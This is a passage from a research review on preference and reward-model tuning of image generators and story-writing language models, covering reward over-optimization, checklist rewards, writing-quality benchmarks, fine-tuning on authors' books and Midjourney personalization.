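Tuning improves automatic scores modestly. *ToPO* reports that Diffusion-DPO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average ImageReward score from 0.07 to 0.25 and that of the larger SDXL from 0.74 to 0.93. The aesthetic predictor's scores rose by only about 0.01 for both models. Switching from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to untuned SDXL raised ImageReward far more than tuning the smaller model did.

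In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), two or three people judged each of 500 image pairs, and they preferred the paper's own, newer method to Diffusion-DPO. This comparison between two ways of tuning the same model doesn't show how much Diffusion-DPO improved on the untuned one.

### DiffusionNFT: learning from good and bad pictures

Zheng and colleagues' DiffusionNFT also generates new pictures and scores them, but its training resembles ordinary pretraining much more closely. It needs only the finished pictures and their scores, so it doesn't have to store the intermediate steps from noise to picture.

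For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures. The method converts each score into a weight r between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average picture. It then adds noise to the finished picture, which gives a known velocity v for the network to predict, and minimizes:

r × (v₊ − v)² + (1 − r) × (v₋ − v)²

In the simplest setting, v₊ is the new model's prediction and v₋ is its mirror image across the old model's prediction. Suppose the old model predicts 5 and the velocity that leads to this picture is 8. For an excellent picture (r = 1), the best new prediction is 8. For a terrible one (r = 0), v₋ should be 8, so the new prediction moves to 2, away from the picture. For an average picture (r = 0.5), the new prediction stays at 5, and for a fairly good one (r = 0.75), it moves to 6.5.

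When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term, which learns from the bad pictures, rewards collapsed almost at once. With both terms, DiffusionNFT reached 98% on GenEval in about 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 95%. Tuning on several rewards together also raised scores from models not used in training, including ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. The Arena study, which trained with DiffusionNFT but replaced the rewards, included a large human evaluation.

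### Rising scores, worsening pictures

The reward model's score can be a poor guide to when to stop tuning. Xu and colleagues saw this with RAFT, a method that repeatedly generates pictures and trains the generator on those with the highest reward. After one round, RAFT's pictures beat those of the untuned model in 49.9% of human comparisons. This fell to 30.9% after two rounds and 21.0% after three. Repeated training on the generator's own output could have caused some of this decline even with a perfect reward model.

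Yang and colleagues tracked scores while tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO. In one run, the average score from their own reward model, DiT-Reward, rose from −0.94 to 5.06. If these scores are taken at face value, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would choose the tuned model's picture over the untuned model's more than 99% of the time. In independent ratings by GPT-5, the untuned model scored 7.29 and the tuned checkpoints averaged 7.41. GPT-5's ratings peaked and then fell while the DiT-Reward score kept rising.

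A matching run on HPSv3 averaged 7.18, slightly below the untuned model. Gemini 3 Flash rated both runs more favorably, placing each above the untuned model on average, but it also favored DiT-Reward. Visible damage appeared in both runs around step 1,020. Faces and objects became stiff and front-facing, and invented details accumulated. HPSv3 tended to exaggerate saturation and contrast, while DiT-Reward sometimes produced muted colors and faces that didn't belong in the picture. Both runs included a KL penalty, but it didn't prevent over-optimization at the strength used.

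### The Arena study

Arena runs a public leaderboard on which users vote between images from two models without knowing which model made which. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes. The votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. The reward model starts from Qwen3.6-27B, a language model that also accepts images, and learns a Bradley-Terry score.

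Ban and colleagues then tuned FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator from Black Forest Labs, on 10,000 prompts from Arena users. In each of 150 rounds, the generator made 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts. When they used only the preference score as the reward, the score kept rising, but quality soon levelled off and then fell.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, an AI model, judged the tuned versions' pictures against the original model's. The version tuned on the Arena reward won at most 50.7% of comparisons, and the version tuned on PickScore was below 50% from the first check. Both versions got steadily worse at including what the prompt asked for, though the Arena version's pictures stayed at least as attractive as the original's.

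To correct this, Ban and colleagues added a faithfulness reward. A language model turned each prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains skulls and whether they are tiny. During training, another model answered the questions, and the reward was the share of yes answers.

Tuning on this reward alone gave a win rate of only 36.6%, because the images lost detail and requested styles. Combining it with the preference score raised the win rate to 58.9%, but the generator sometimes added objects that made a yes more likely. For example, when a prompt asked for children's toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

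Another checklist therefore penalized additions the user hadn't requested. It applied only to prompts that called for strict adherence, such as a spaceship "with no background". A short prompt like "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention, so the generator could add scenery without a penalty. The win rate was 64.2% with this restriction and 60.5% when the checklist applied to every prompt.

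Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of this improved model and found two recurring problems. The generator added unrequested garbled text, for example on a napkin, and it made photorealistic pictures when the prompt asked for another style. For instance, a prompt for a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow produced something close to a photograph.

They built a detector for each problem. The text detector looks at one picture, while the photorealism detector compares the tuned model's picture with the original model's picture for the same prompt. When either finds a problem, the training program cancels any positive preference reward:

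new preference reward = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference score relative to the batch average, and v is 1 if a detector finds a problem and 0 if not. Suppose a café scene has a preference score of 1.5 and a faithfulness score of 0.2, for a total of 1.7. If the text on the napkin is garbled, the 1.5 becomes 0 and the total falls to 0.2. A plainer scene with no garbled text, a preference score of 0.5 and the same faithfulness score totals 0.7, so it ranks above the more striking picture.

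The veto never raises a picture's score. A clean picture with a preference score of 0 still gets 0, and a garbled picture that already has −0.8 keeps −0.8. Adding a bonus for passing the detectors would give the generator one more score to exploit. When Ban and colleagues tried a bonus, the win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% with vetoes.

The final model averages the weights of two versions, one trained with vetoes and one without. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred each version to untuned FLUX.2-dev, along with the Arena scores from human votes. All versions use the Arena reward model.

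| Rewards used in tuning | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 50 | 50 | 1132.8 |
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 | not reported |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 | not reported |
| The same, plus limits on additions | 64.2 | 56.1 | 1190.3 |
| The same, plus vetoes | 63.5 | 56.7 | not reported |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0 | 57.2 | 1202.1 |

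The final model gained 69 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original. About 57 of those points came before the vetoes were added. The remaining 12 are within the margin of error, and the AI judges barely distinguished the versions with and without vetoes, so the checklists seem to account for most of the improvement. But the vetoes changed which prompts went well. Each version had more than 200 clear losses, and only 92 were on the same prompts, which is probably why averaging the two versions helped.

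Ban and colleagues also tuned Ideogram 4, the highest-ranked open model on the leaderboard. They used no vetoes because they saw no clear exploits. Tuning damaged the model's strong lettering, however, so they added a reward for text that matched the prompt. The model's score rose from 1204 to 1223.5, enough to win about 53% of comparisons with the original. That gain is not much larger than the margins of error, 13 points for the tuned model and 4 for the original. When tuned on the preference and lettering rewards alone, the model won only 26.6% of Gemini's comparisons, so a poor reward can do more harm to a strong generator.

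The choice of rewards mattered more than the training method. Ban and colleagues also tuned FLUX.2-dev with the rewards from the original DiffusionNFT recipe, including PickScore and HPSv2, and Gemini chose the result over the untuned model only 29% of the time. The number of votes mattered less. With preference, faithfulness and the limits on additions in place, the win rate was 53.7% for a reward model trained on about 10,000 votes, 60.7% for 100,000 votes and 64.2% for the full set. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the final model trained with PickScore even had a higher win rate against untuned FLUX.2-dev (62.3%) than the one trained with the Arena reward model (57.2%).

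The AI-judged figures are probably a little high, because Ban and colleagues chose the best of five checkpoints on the same prompts they used to report the results. The human votes don't have this problem, but they come from Arena, as do the votes used to build the reward model, so part of the gain could reflect what Arena's users in particular like.

A win rate of 58.8% corresponds to about 62 Elo points, so this gain is nearly the same size as ReFL's, even though the Arena team began with a much stronger generator. The raters and prompts also differed, so it is hard to say whether the methods have improved. But neither result suggests that preference tuning alone transformed image generators.

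### Why does a learned score invite these failures?

A reward model's score is partly a measure of what people like and partly error. If a generator makes 24 equally good pictures and the scoring errors have a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring picture will appear about two points better than average purely by chance. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce pictures like that one.

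Random errors in a reward model's scores do little lasting harm, since they push the generator in different directions on different prompts and mostly cancel out. Systematic errors add up across prompts. For example, if the reward model slightly overrates contrast, every prompt pushes the generator towards more contrast.

This can happen even when the score is right about nearly every picture in its training data. People may often prefer the slightly more vivid of two pictures. If the data contains few pictures so vivid that people dislike them, the reward model has little chance to learn where the preference reverses. Tuning then produces the kind of pictures for which the training data did the least to correct the score.

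Similarly, if realistic textures usually win votes, a reward model can learn to favor them in general. It then has to interpret the prompt well to avoid favoring them when the prompt asks for a storybook illustration. Guo and colleagues found that HPSv3 often fails to do this.

A single score also lets a gain in one quality offset a loss in another. If better lighting adds 0.5 and a missing object subtracts 0.3, making both changes still raises the reward by 0.2. Ban and colleagues say this is why their preference-only models became less faithful. Separate checklists increase the penalty for the loss, but they can't prevent every such trade-off, and a veto works only against an exploit that someone has already noticed.

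These biases have sources besides the voters. Yang and colleagues trained DiT-Reward on the same mixture of preference data as HPSv3, yet tuning a generator on each model's scores produced different faults. They think this is because the two models are built on different networks. DiT-Reward's image generator may capture structure better, while HPSv3's vision-language model may interpret instructions better.

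### Average appeal and personal taste

Tuning can make a generator's pictures more appealing on average. This gain probably includes fewer defects and more faithful pictures as well as better-looking ones. But a 60% win rate, like an ordinary preference score, can hide divided tastes. Every voter might prefer the tuned model's picture 60% of the time, or 60% of voters might always prefer it while the other 40%, for whom tuning made the generator worse, always prefer the original.

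The Arena votes can't show which case is closer to the truth, because the leaderboard pools them into one score per model. Average gains also don't always carry over to new raters. In the PAMELA user study, participants preferred untuned images to ones tuned on generic scores. To show that tuning can serve one person's taste, researchers would need to collect many choices from each person and test whether that person prefers images from a generator tuned on their own choices to images from one tuned on everyone's.

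## How well do reward models judge writing, and what makes a language model write better?

A reward model for text has to judge facts, reasoning, safety and instruction-following as well as prose. Most of its training data concerns those other qualities, and many reward models do little better than guessing when two texts differ mainly in the quality of the writing. The clearest improvements in machine writing come from narrower training, either on stories alone or on the books of one author.

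### What text reward models learn from

Developers usually start with a trained language model and add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of a text into a single number. They then train the whole network on pairs of texts with the Bradley-Terry penalty. This produces a scalar reward model, which scores each text separately. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built story judges this way in *LitBench*. A generative reward model instead takes in both texts at once and outputs "A" or "B" to indicate the better one, sometimes after a critique that compares them.

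The training pairs cover a wide range of assistant tasks. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of one open mixture, which has about 796,000 samples from eight sources. The largest source, with 43% of the samples, is GPT-4's judgments, mainly of whether answers followed instructions and were truthful. Another 20% of the samples concern complex reasoning, and most of the rest cover helpfulness, safety and general conversation. None of the eight sources is a collection of creative writing, though newer mixtures sometimes include a little. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained on 60,000 pairs that included some Reddit stories, alongside code, mathematics, safety and general assistance.

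This emphasis makes sense because a user with a question about medication needs a true answer more than an elegant one. But if the better-written answer in a pair is usually also the more accurate one, a reward model can end up learning almost nothing about prose, much as image reward models can end up learning very little about the prompt. Some of the style it does learn is an assistant's manner, such as politeness. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three collections of human feedback and found that people favored the more polite response in two of them, but not in general votes from a public arena.

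Reward models' skill on general tests doesn't carry over well to judging writing. Li and colleagues ran several public reward models on seven tests. RM-R1-14B, a generative model, was right on 81% of pairs in RM-Bench, a general test, but on 65% of pairs of Reddit stories and 59% in a test of writing quality. UltraRM-13B did better on the stories (70%) than on RM-Bench (57%).

### WritingPreferenceBench

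In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure literary judgment on its own. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of answers in eight broad genres, including fiction, poetry, scripts and advertising. Two creative-writing teachers drafted the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them. One task asks for a poem about a grandmother's dead refrigerator, now used as a storage cabinet, with an old shopping list on its door. Twenty language models wrote five answers to each task, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request.

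Trained annotators then scored the remaining answers from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The test included only pairs where at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts were not too different in length. The table shows how often each reward model picked the text that the annotators preferred.

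| Reward model | Type | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

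The scalar models averaged 52.7%. Ying and colleagues contrast this with the 95% that reward models reach on RewardBench, a standard test of safety, factual accuracy and instruction following, and conclude that preference training mostly teaches a model to detect errors. Fourteen general language models that judged the pairs without special training did about the same, averaging 53.9%.

The conclusion is plausible, but the 42-point drop overstates the evidence for it. RewardBench and WritingPreferenceBench contain different texts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of removing errors. Researchers would have to test the same pairs with the errors put back. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poems well. Its English results also match Skywork-Gemma's to the decimal in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake.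 RM-Mistral-7B clearly learned something, because its score falls outside the range of 46% to 54% that guessing on 1,200 pairs would almost always produce.

Ying and colleagues also report large swings in scores between genres, such as AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the category has about 11 pairs and that AceMath got two of them right. Swings that large are expected with so few pairs.

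The high score of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B led Ying and colleagues to argue that judging style requires explicit reasoning before the verdict. However, the two other models in its family also reason first, and they scored between 50% and 63%. Among the general language models, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't, scored 68.7%. Text length may also have helped RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, the one strong model, because the matching still left the preferred English texts averaging 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840.

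Newer general models are still often wrong. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a sample of the same pairs. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, GLM-5.1 scored 59.1% and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning turned on, scored 63.9%. Giving the models written criteria raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2%, but made no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's and slightly lowered GLM-5.1's.

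### LitBench

Fein and colleagues tried to remedy this by training the judge on stories. Their dataset, LitBench, contains pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas and others reply with stories. The preferred story in each pair is the one with more upvotes. LitBench has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

Upvotes depend on more than quality. Stories that appear early have longer to collect votes, so the researchers paired stories only if the more popular one had appeared later. They also required a vote gap of at least 25%. The longer story still won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until it won about half the time. This cleaning mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy, even though it had nine times as much data.

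After training on the cleaned pairs, the best scalar and generative models both reached 78% accuracy. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters that was not trained on the pairs scored 58%, slightly better than guessing, and the best general judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%. The trained generative models did worse, at 72%, when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

In both studies, the training data probably matters more than the format of the verdict, which may explain why this result seems to contradict what Ying and colleagues found. A scalar model trained on thousands of examples of what a forum's readers like can predict their votes, but the scalar models in WritingPreferenceBench had learned mainly from other kinds of judgment. LitBench also has an advantage because its training and test stories come from the same forum and reflect the same taste. When the researchers read 50 pairs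 themselves, they found that the winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke.

The trained reward model did less well on machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the reward model ranked them, and 46 people compared the top story with the bottom one. They chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41% of the time, which is a small margin between the best and worst ranked of 64 stories. The generated stories may have differed little, or the reward model may have learned features of Reddit fiction that don't separate good machine stories from bad ones.

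General preference training may even add new faults to a judge. Nik Khah (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through successive training stages. Training made the models' judgments depend more on a story's length and on which story came first. When asked which text was more creative, the trained models also no longer reliably chose a story over the same words in scrambled order.

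### How much of good writing fits in a rubric?

If a learned score measures the quality of prose poorly, developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies to a text, such as whether the plot is coherent or the characters have clear motives. Ban and colleagues used similar checklists to keep an image generator faithful to its prompt, but faithfulness is much easier to put into yes-or-no questions than literary quality is.

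Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much of people's judgment such criteria can capture. They gathered 317 million real decisions about 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from merged code to short stories. For fiction, the decisions included upvotes, magazine selections, awards and book deals. For each kind of decision, they trained one model to predict it from automatic checks and written criteria, and a second model that also used the full text. If the second model predicts better, people are rewarding something in the text that the checks and criteria don't capture.

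Spangher and colleagues used four methods to discover criteria and estimated how much any undiscovered criteria would add, so that they wouldn't mistake the flaws of one rubric for a limit of rubrics in general. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, criteria could account for at least 85% of the preference that the full model captured. In a group of fields that included creative writing and peer review, the share was between 61% and 85%. They also found that putting more weight on written criteria made a preference model lose some of what the criteria left out. A rubric can therefore improve stories in the ways it lists while pushing them away from qualities that readers value but can't easily name.

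### Training a story writer with rubrics

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, with no human labels and no stronger teacher during training. For each prompt, the model writes eight stories. A frozen copy of the same model compares them two at a time on one criterion, and a story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven stories that it beats.

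Comparisons help because an absolute score such as "8/10" has no clear meaning without a reference text, as *UniCreative* (2026) points out. They also remain informative as the writer improves, when absolute scores can bunch together near the top of the scale.

Training begins with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally:

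reward = ½ × win rate on the newest criterion + ½ × average win rate on the earlier criteria

Suppose three criteria are active and a story beats five of its seven rivals on the newest, three on the first and six on the second. Its reward is ½ × 5/7 + ½ × (3/7 + 6/7)/2, or about 0.68.

The schedule is meant to prevent over-optimization. When Motwani and colleagues trained on one criterion for 200 steps, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. With a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the reward also rose steadily, while the win rate against the original model levelled off between 55% and 65%. With comparisons and a changing rubric, the win rate reached about 75% after 1,300 steps. GPT-5.2 was the judge in these tests.

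The most useful evidence is a blind comparison by three annotators, who each judged the same 500 pairs of stories and preferred the tuned model's story 70.5% of the time. They preferred it less often on each individual quality, from 61.5% of the time for coherence to 66.5% for creativity. The annotators agreed with each other moderately well.

Other checks gave weaker results. On another set of prompts, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the tuned model's stories only 59.2% of the time, and it gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the original model's stories (40.0 against 40.8). The tuned model still lost 60% of comparisons with an untuned model twice its size, down from 88% before tuning. In one published pair of examples, both versions of the story open with a diplomat's boots on the ground, and the tuned version differs mainly in having more concrete detail around them.

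The comparisons seem to matter more than the schedule. On one story test judged by GPT-5.2, the model tuned with the full method beat the original 73.9% of the time. That fell to 69.6% when a fixed rubric replaced the schedule, and to 55.7% when absolute scores replaced the comparisons.

A 4-billion-parameter judge can teach a model to write better stories, even though far larger models barely beat guessing on WritingPreferenceBench. Motwani and colleagues argue that recognizing the better of two stories is easier than writing one, and they found that the stories Qwen3-4B picked from a batch of its own were better than those it wrote in a single attempt. It probably also helps that the judge's random errors mostly cancel out, as they do in image tuning, and that a small model's stories often differ in basic competence, which is easier to judge than whether a competent story is also creative.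 If these differences in competence do help, the method should bring smaller gains once the stories are competent. In their tests, the win rate instead rose with model size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion, but their largest model is still far from the frontier.

Human tests like this one are valuable because much of the research on training models to write stories uses other models to judge the stories. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes as its standard of quality, so its main result holds only relative to that model's judgments.

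### Lambert's explanation: too many objectives

Lambert, who has spent years training language models, thinks they could write well but that several stages of training work against it. According to the Interconnects essay, preference training balances style against helpfulness, clarity and honesty, and style gets the least attention because it is the hardest to measure. Annotators paid a fixed sum per comparison have a reason to move on instead of rewarding an answer that takes time to appreciate. Developers then average the preferences of people who disagree about good writing, which suppresses quirks. Training also rewards easier signals such as length and flattery, and teaches models to stay neutral, although strong writing often takes a side.

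A balance of this kind can leave style with little influence on the result. Suppose a reward gives style a weight of 0.1 and everything else a weight of 0.9. An answer that is a full point better in style loses to one that is just 0.12 points better in everything else. A single reward model has no such explicit weights, but a dataset made up mostly of reasoning and factual questions can have much the same effect.

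Commercial incentives add to the problem. Lambert says no developer is ready to give up mathematical or coding ability for slightly better prose, because little of the money in AI comes from writing. He cites GPT-4.5, which wrote somewhat better than its predecessors but was too slow and expensive to keep. Many users want information quickly, and Lambert says a literary masterpiece would be a worse answer for much of his own use.

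The composition of the training data and the poor transfer from general tests to writing both fit this account. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) supports one part of it more directly, because Lambert lists sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the easier signals. However, the evidence comes from automatic judges, including a reward model trained on LitBench. A reward model trained on a Reddit forum's preferences might score a less sycophantic model's writing higher for reasons that other readers don't share.

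A stronger test would give a model a single literary objective and see whether good writing follows.

### Fine-tuning on one author's books

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programs in creative writing and asked them to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each excerpt of up to 450 words, the writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

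GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage. They left the passages that the human writers had to recreate out of the training data. Each fine-tuned copy learned to produce the original passages from their descriptions. Nobody compared or rated outputs during this training.

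The 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts without knowing which were AI-generated. In some comparisons they chose the excerpt they thought was better written, and in others the one they thought was closer to the author's style.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: chosen | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: chosen |
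|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| MFA readers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the results because they divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. When readers must pick one of the two, this squares the odds of choosing the AI excerpt. If readers choose the AI excerpt 70% of the time, its odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the human excerpt's are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so the odds ratio is 5.4. The percentages for the prompted models follow from their odds ratios in the same way.

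Trained readers chose the prompted models' writing over an MFA writer's about a quarter of the time, and the fine-tuned models' writing more than half the time. General readers already preferred the quality of the prompted models' writing, and fine-tuning increased that preference. However, they rarely agreed with each other about individual excerpts.

Part of the improvement seems to come from losing the habits of an AI assistant. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers liked prompted excerpts less the more detectable they were, and the number of clichés explained about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés contributed almost nothing.

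The study used 450-word excerpts, so it didn't test plot or pacing over a whole book, and the model didn't have to decide what should happen. The human writers were imitating someone else, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the AI to these writers' own work or to the original author. Each fine-tuned model also contributed just one excerpt, which was compared with three human excerpts in turn. But the result didn't depend on a few authors. When judging quality, readers chose the AI more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors, and the amount an author had published made little difference.

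In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), many of the writers responded to their own blind choices by beginning to value writing for the process and intention behind it rather than for the quality of the prose.

### Good prose without preference learning

GPT-4o had already gone through preference training before the researchers fine-tuned it on books. It had evidently kept its ability to write less generically, because fine-tuning brought that ability out cheaply. Fine-tuning and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author. The ordinary assistant's prose is therefore a poor guide to what the underlying model can write.

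This supports Lambert's claim that the training target matters more than a fundamental lack of ability. But it counts against his view that good writing would need an entirely new post-training process, because a fairly light fine-tune was enough for short excerpts when the content was supplied.

These results don't show that preference training caused the bad prose. The fine-tuned models were trained on an author's complete works, while the prompted ones were given 20 excerpts, so some of the gain may come from having more examples. The prompted results also combine three models and cover 50 authors instead of 30. To separate the causes, researchers could take a model before and after preference training, fine-tune both versions on the same books and compare the excerpts they write. They could also train a third copy on readers' choices between imitations of the same author.

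Books have an advantage over ratings because they contain much more information. A choice between two stories, each hundreds of words long, shows at most which one is better. If the rater disliked one because of a single dead metaphor, the training signal still applies to the whole story. A good passage from a novel gives the model a target for every token, so it shows what to write at each point.

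Human taste still enters this process, but before training, when publishers, prize juries and the literature students who chose the authors select the texts. In that sense the method resembles the filtering of LAION's images more than reinforcement learning, except that each model learns a single author's style instead of an average of everyone's favorites. It also avoids the reward model's weakness, since no automatic judge has to recognize good prose. But it requires somebody to provide enough writing of the desired kind, which is possible for a reader who loves one author but not for one who wants something new.

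### Evidence on newer models

Developers have since replaced all three models that Chakrabarty and colleagues prompted, so their finding that trained readers prefer human writing may be out of date. They also cite a blind quiz, published by The New York Times in March 2026, in which ordinary readers again favored AI writing. More than 86,000 readers compared passages, and 54% preferred the AI-generated text. The margin is narrow, and readers who choose to take a quiz on AI writing are not a random sample.

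Smaller current models still have obvious weaknesses. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) gave 160 story tasks to six open models with at most about 20 billion parameters each. When the models received the full instructions at once, automatic judges scored their stories 3.2 out of 5 for structure but only 2.4 for originality, the lowest score among the five qualities judged.

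The same models did worse when the requirements arrived one at a time over five to nine messages, which is how many people develop a story with a chatbot. In one task, the user reveals only in the fifth message that the heroine, who believes she is the last human alive, is an android, and the model has to work this into a story it has already written. Across all tasks, the structure score fell from 3.2 to 2.8, and the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 74%. Three human raters confirmed the loss of structure on a sample of 50 pairs. Structure was weaker even in stories that met equally many requirements, so missed requirements don't fully explain the drop. Part of the disappointment with AI prose may therefore come from the way people request it. The effect varied a lot between models. On a combined measure of structure and instruction-following, Gemma 4 12B kept 88% of its performance,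 while the weakest model kept 45%.

### Are the gains smaller than for images?

The gains from tuning image models and story models can reasonably be compared only by how often people prefer a tuned model's output to the original model's. The tuned model won about 60% of the time in the best image studies and 70.5% in the story study by Motwani and colleagues. The story gain is about 151 Elo points, more than twice the gain for images.

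The larger number for text doesn't mean that preference tuning works better there, because the starting models, prompts and raters all differed. Qwen3-4B is a small model with plenty of room to improve, while the Arena team started with strong generators and gained less on the stronger of the two. The results from single-author fine-tuning can't be put on the same scale, because readers compared those models with human writers and never directly with the untuned model. Still, these figures don't support the idea that training on judgments of quality improves pictures but not prose.

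## How well can a model learn one person's taste?

A personalized reward model usually learns a user's taste from their earlier choices. For images, such models predict individual choices somewhat better than population scores do. But in a blind comparison, six people only slightly preferred pictures tuned to their own taste over pictures tuned to someone else's. For writing, the most detailed study reports high accuracy, but the way it selected results inflates that figure. Few readers have judged stories written for them.

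### Midjourney's personalization

A prompt such as "a cat in a field of poppies" leaves the light, the colors and most of the composition open. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, Midjourney used to fill these gaps using its community's combined preferences, and it introduced personalization to use the individual user's instead. Users pick the image they prefer from each pair shown on the company's website. At first, the feature needed at least 200 such choices, or "likes" on other people's pictures.

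A Midjourney user who has ranked enough images can add "--p" to a prompt to apply their profile. *Personalization*, a Midjourney documentation page from the version 6 period, describes another setting that controls how strongly the profile affects the picture, from 0 to 1,000 with a default of 100. Each profile has a short code that other people can add to their prompts to apply it.

Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards* announced a faster system that lets one person keep several profiles. A profile needs 40 ratings to start and should be fairly stable by 200. It still improves with 2,000, but users no longer need 10,000. The same update added moodboards, which require no comparisons. The user uploads pictures they like, and the model takes its style from them.

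Midjourney has since made personalization central to its product. Its announcement *V7 Alpha* introduced the first model with personalization on by default, and *V8 Alpha* encouraged users to turn personalization up to maximum strength. Profiles made for version 7 also work with version 8. None of these announcements explains how a profile changes the picture or reports how often users prefer the personalized result in blind comparisons.

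nijijourney's *Introducing Personalization!* (2024) describes an informal blind test by the developers of niji, an anime version of Midjourney. They made a style from each participant's ratings, generated pictures in all the styles, shuffled the pictures together and had the participants pick their favorites. Many of the pictures looked dubious to the developer who ran the test, but the participants whose ratings had shaped those pictures reportedly picked them every time. The post gives no numbers, so it's hard to say how strong this evidence is.

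The developers invited ten people to make about 10,000 ratings each, and three of the resulting styles were identical. Two people hadn't shown up, and the organizer had filled in the ratings three times himself. Evidently one person's ratings can be consistent enough to identify them, at least with that many ratings, but this doesn't show how much the person will like the pictures the model generates.

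The niji developers also found that style and subject are hard to separate. Several profiles drew unusually handsome men, and all of them belonged to women. Profiles also differed sharply in how well they drew a cat in pajamas, apparently depending on whether the owner liked cats. According to the post, someone who only rates pictures of women will get a style that draws men badly. A profile can therefore learn which subjects a person cares about and apply that to prompts where it doesn't help.

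### What does a choice between two pictures reveal?

Gwern, who wrote *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, rated 5,445 pairs of images in a week before version 7 came out. The resulting profile visibly reduced the saturated colors and single centered figures of Midjourney's default look. But the ratings after about the first 400 seemed to add very little.

Gwern's main complaint was that the two pictures in a pair usually had nothing in common. Someone who prefers an abstract painting to a photograph of a swimsuit model may dislike photographs, swimsuits, the colors or the pose, and a single choice doesn't show which. If both pictures showed the same subject in different styles, the choice would reveal more about style. Many pairs also included malformed images, and some images appeared repeatedly.

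Other pairs were too easy to predict. The information in a yes-or-no answer depends on how sure the model already was:

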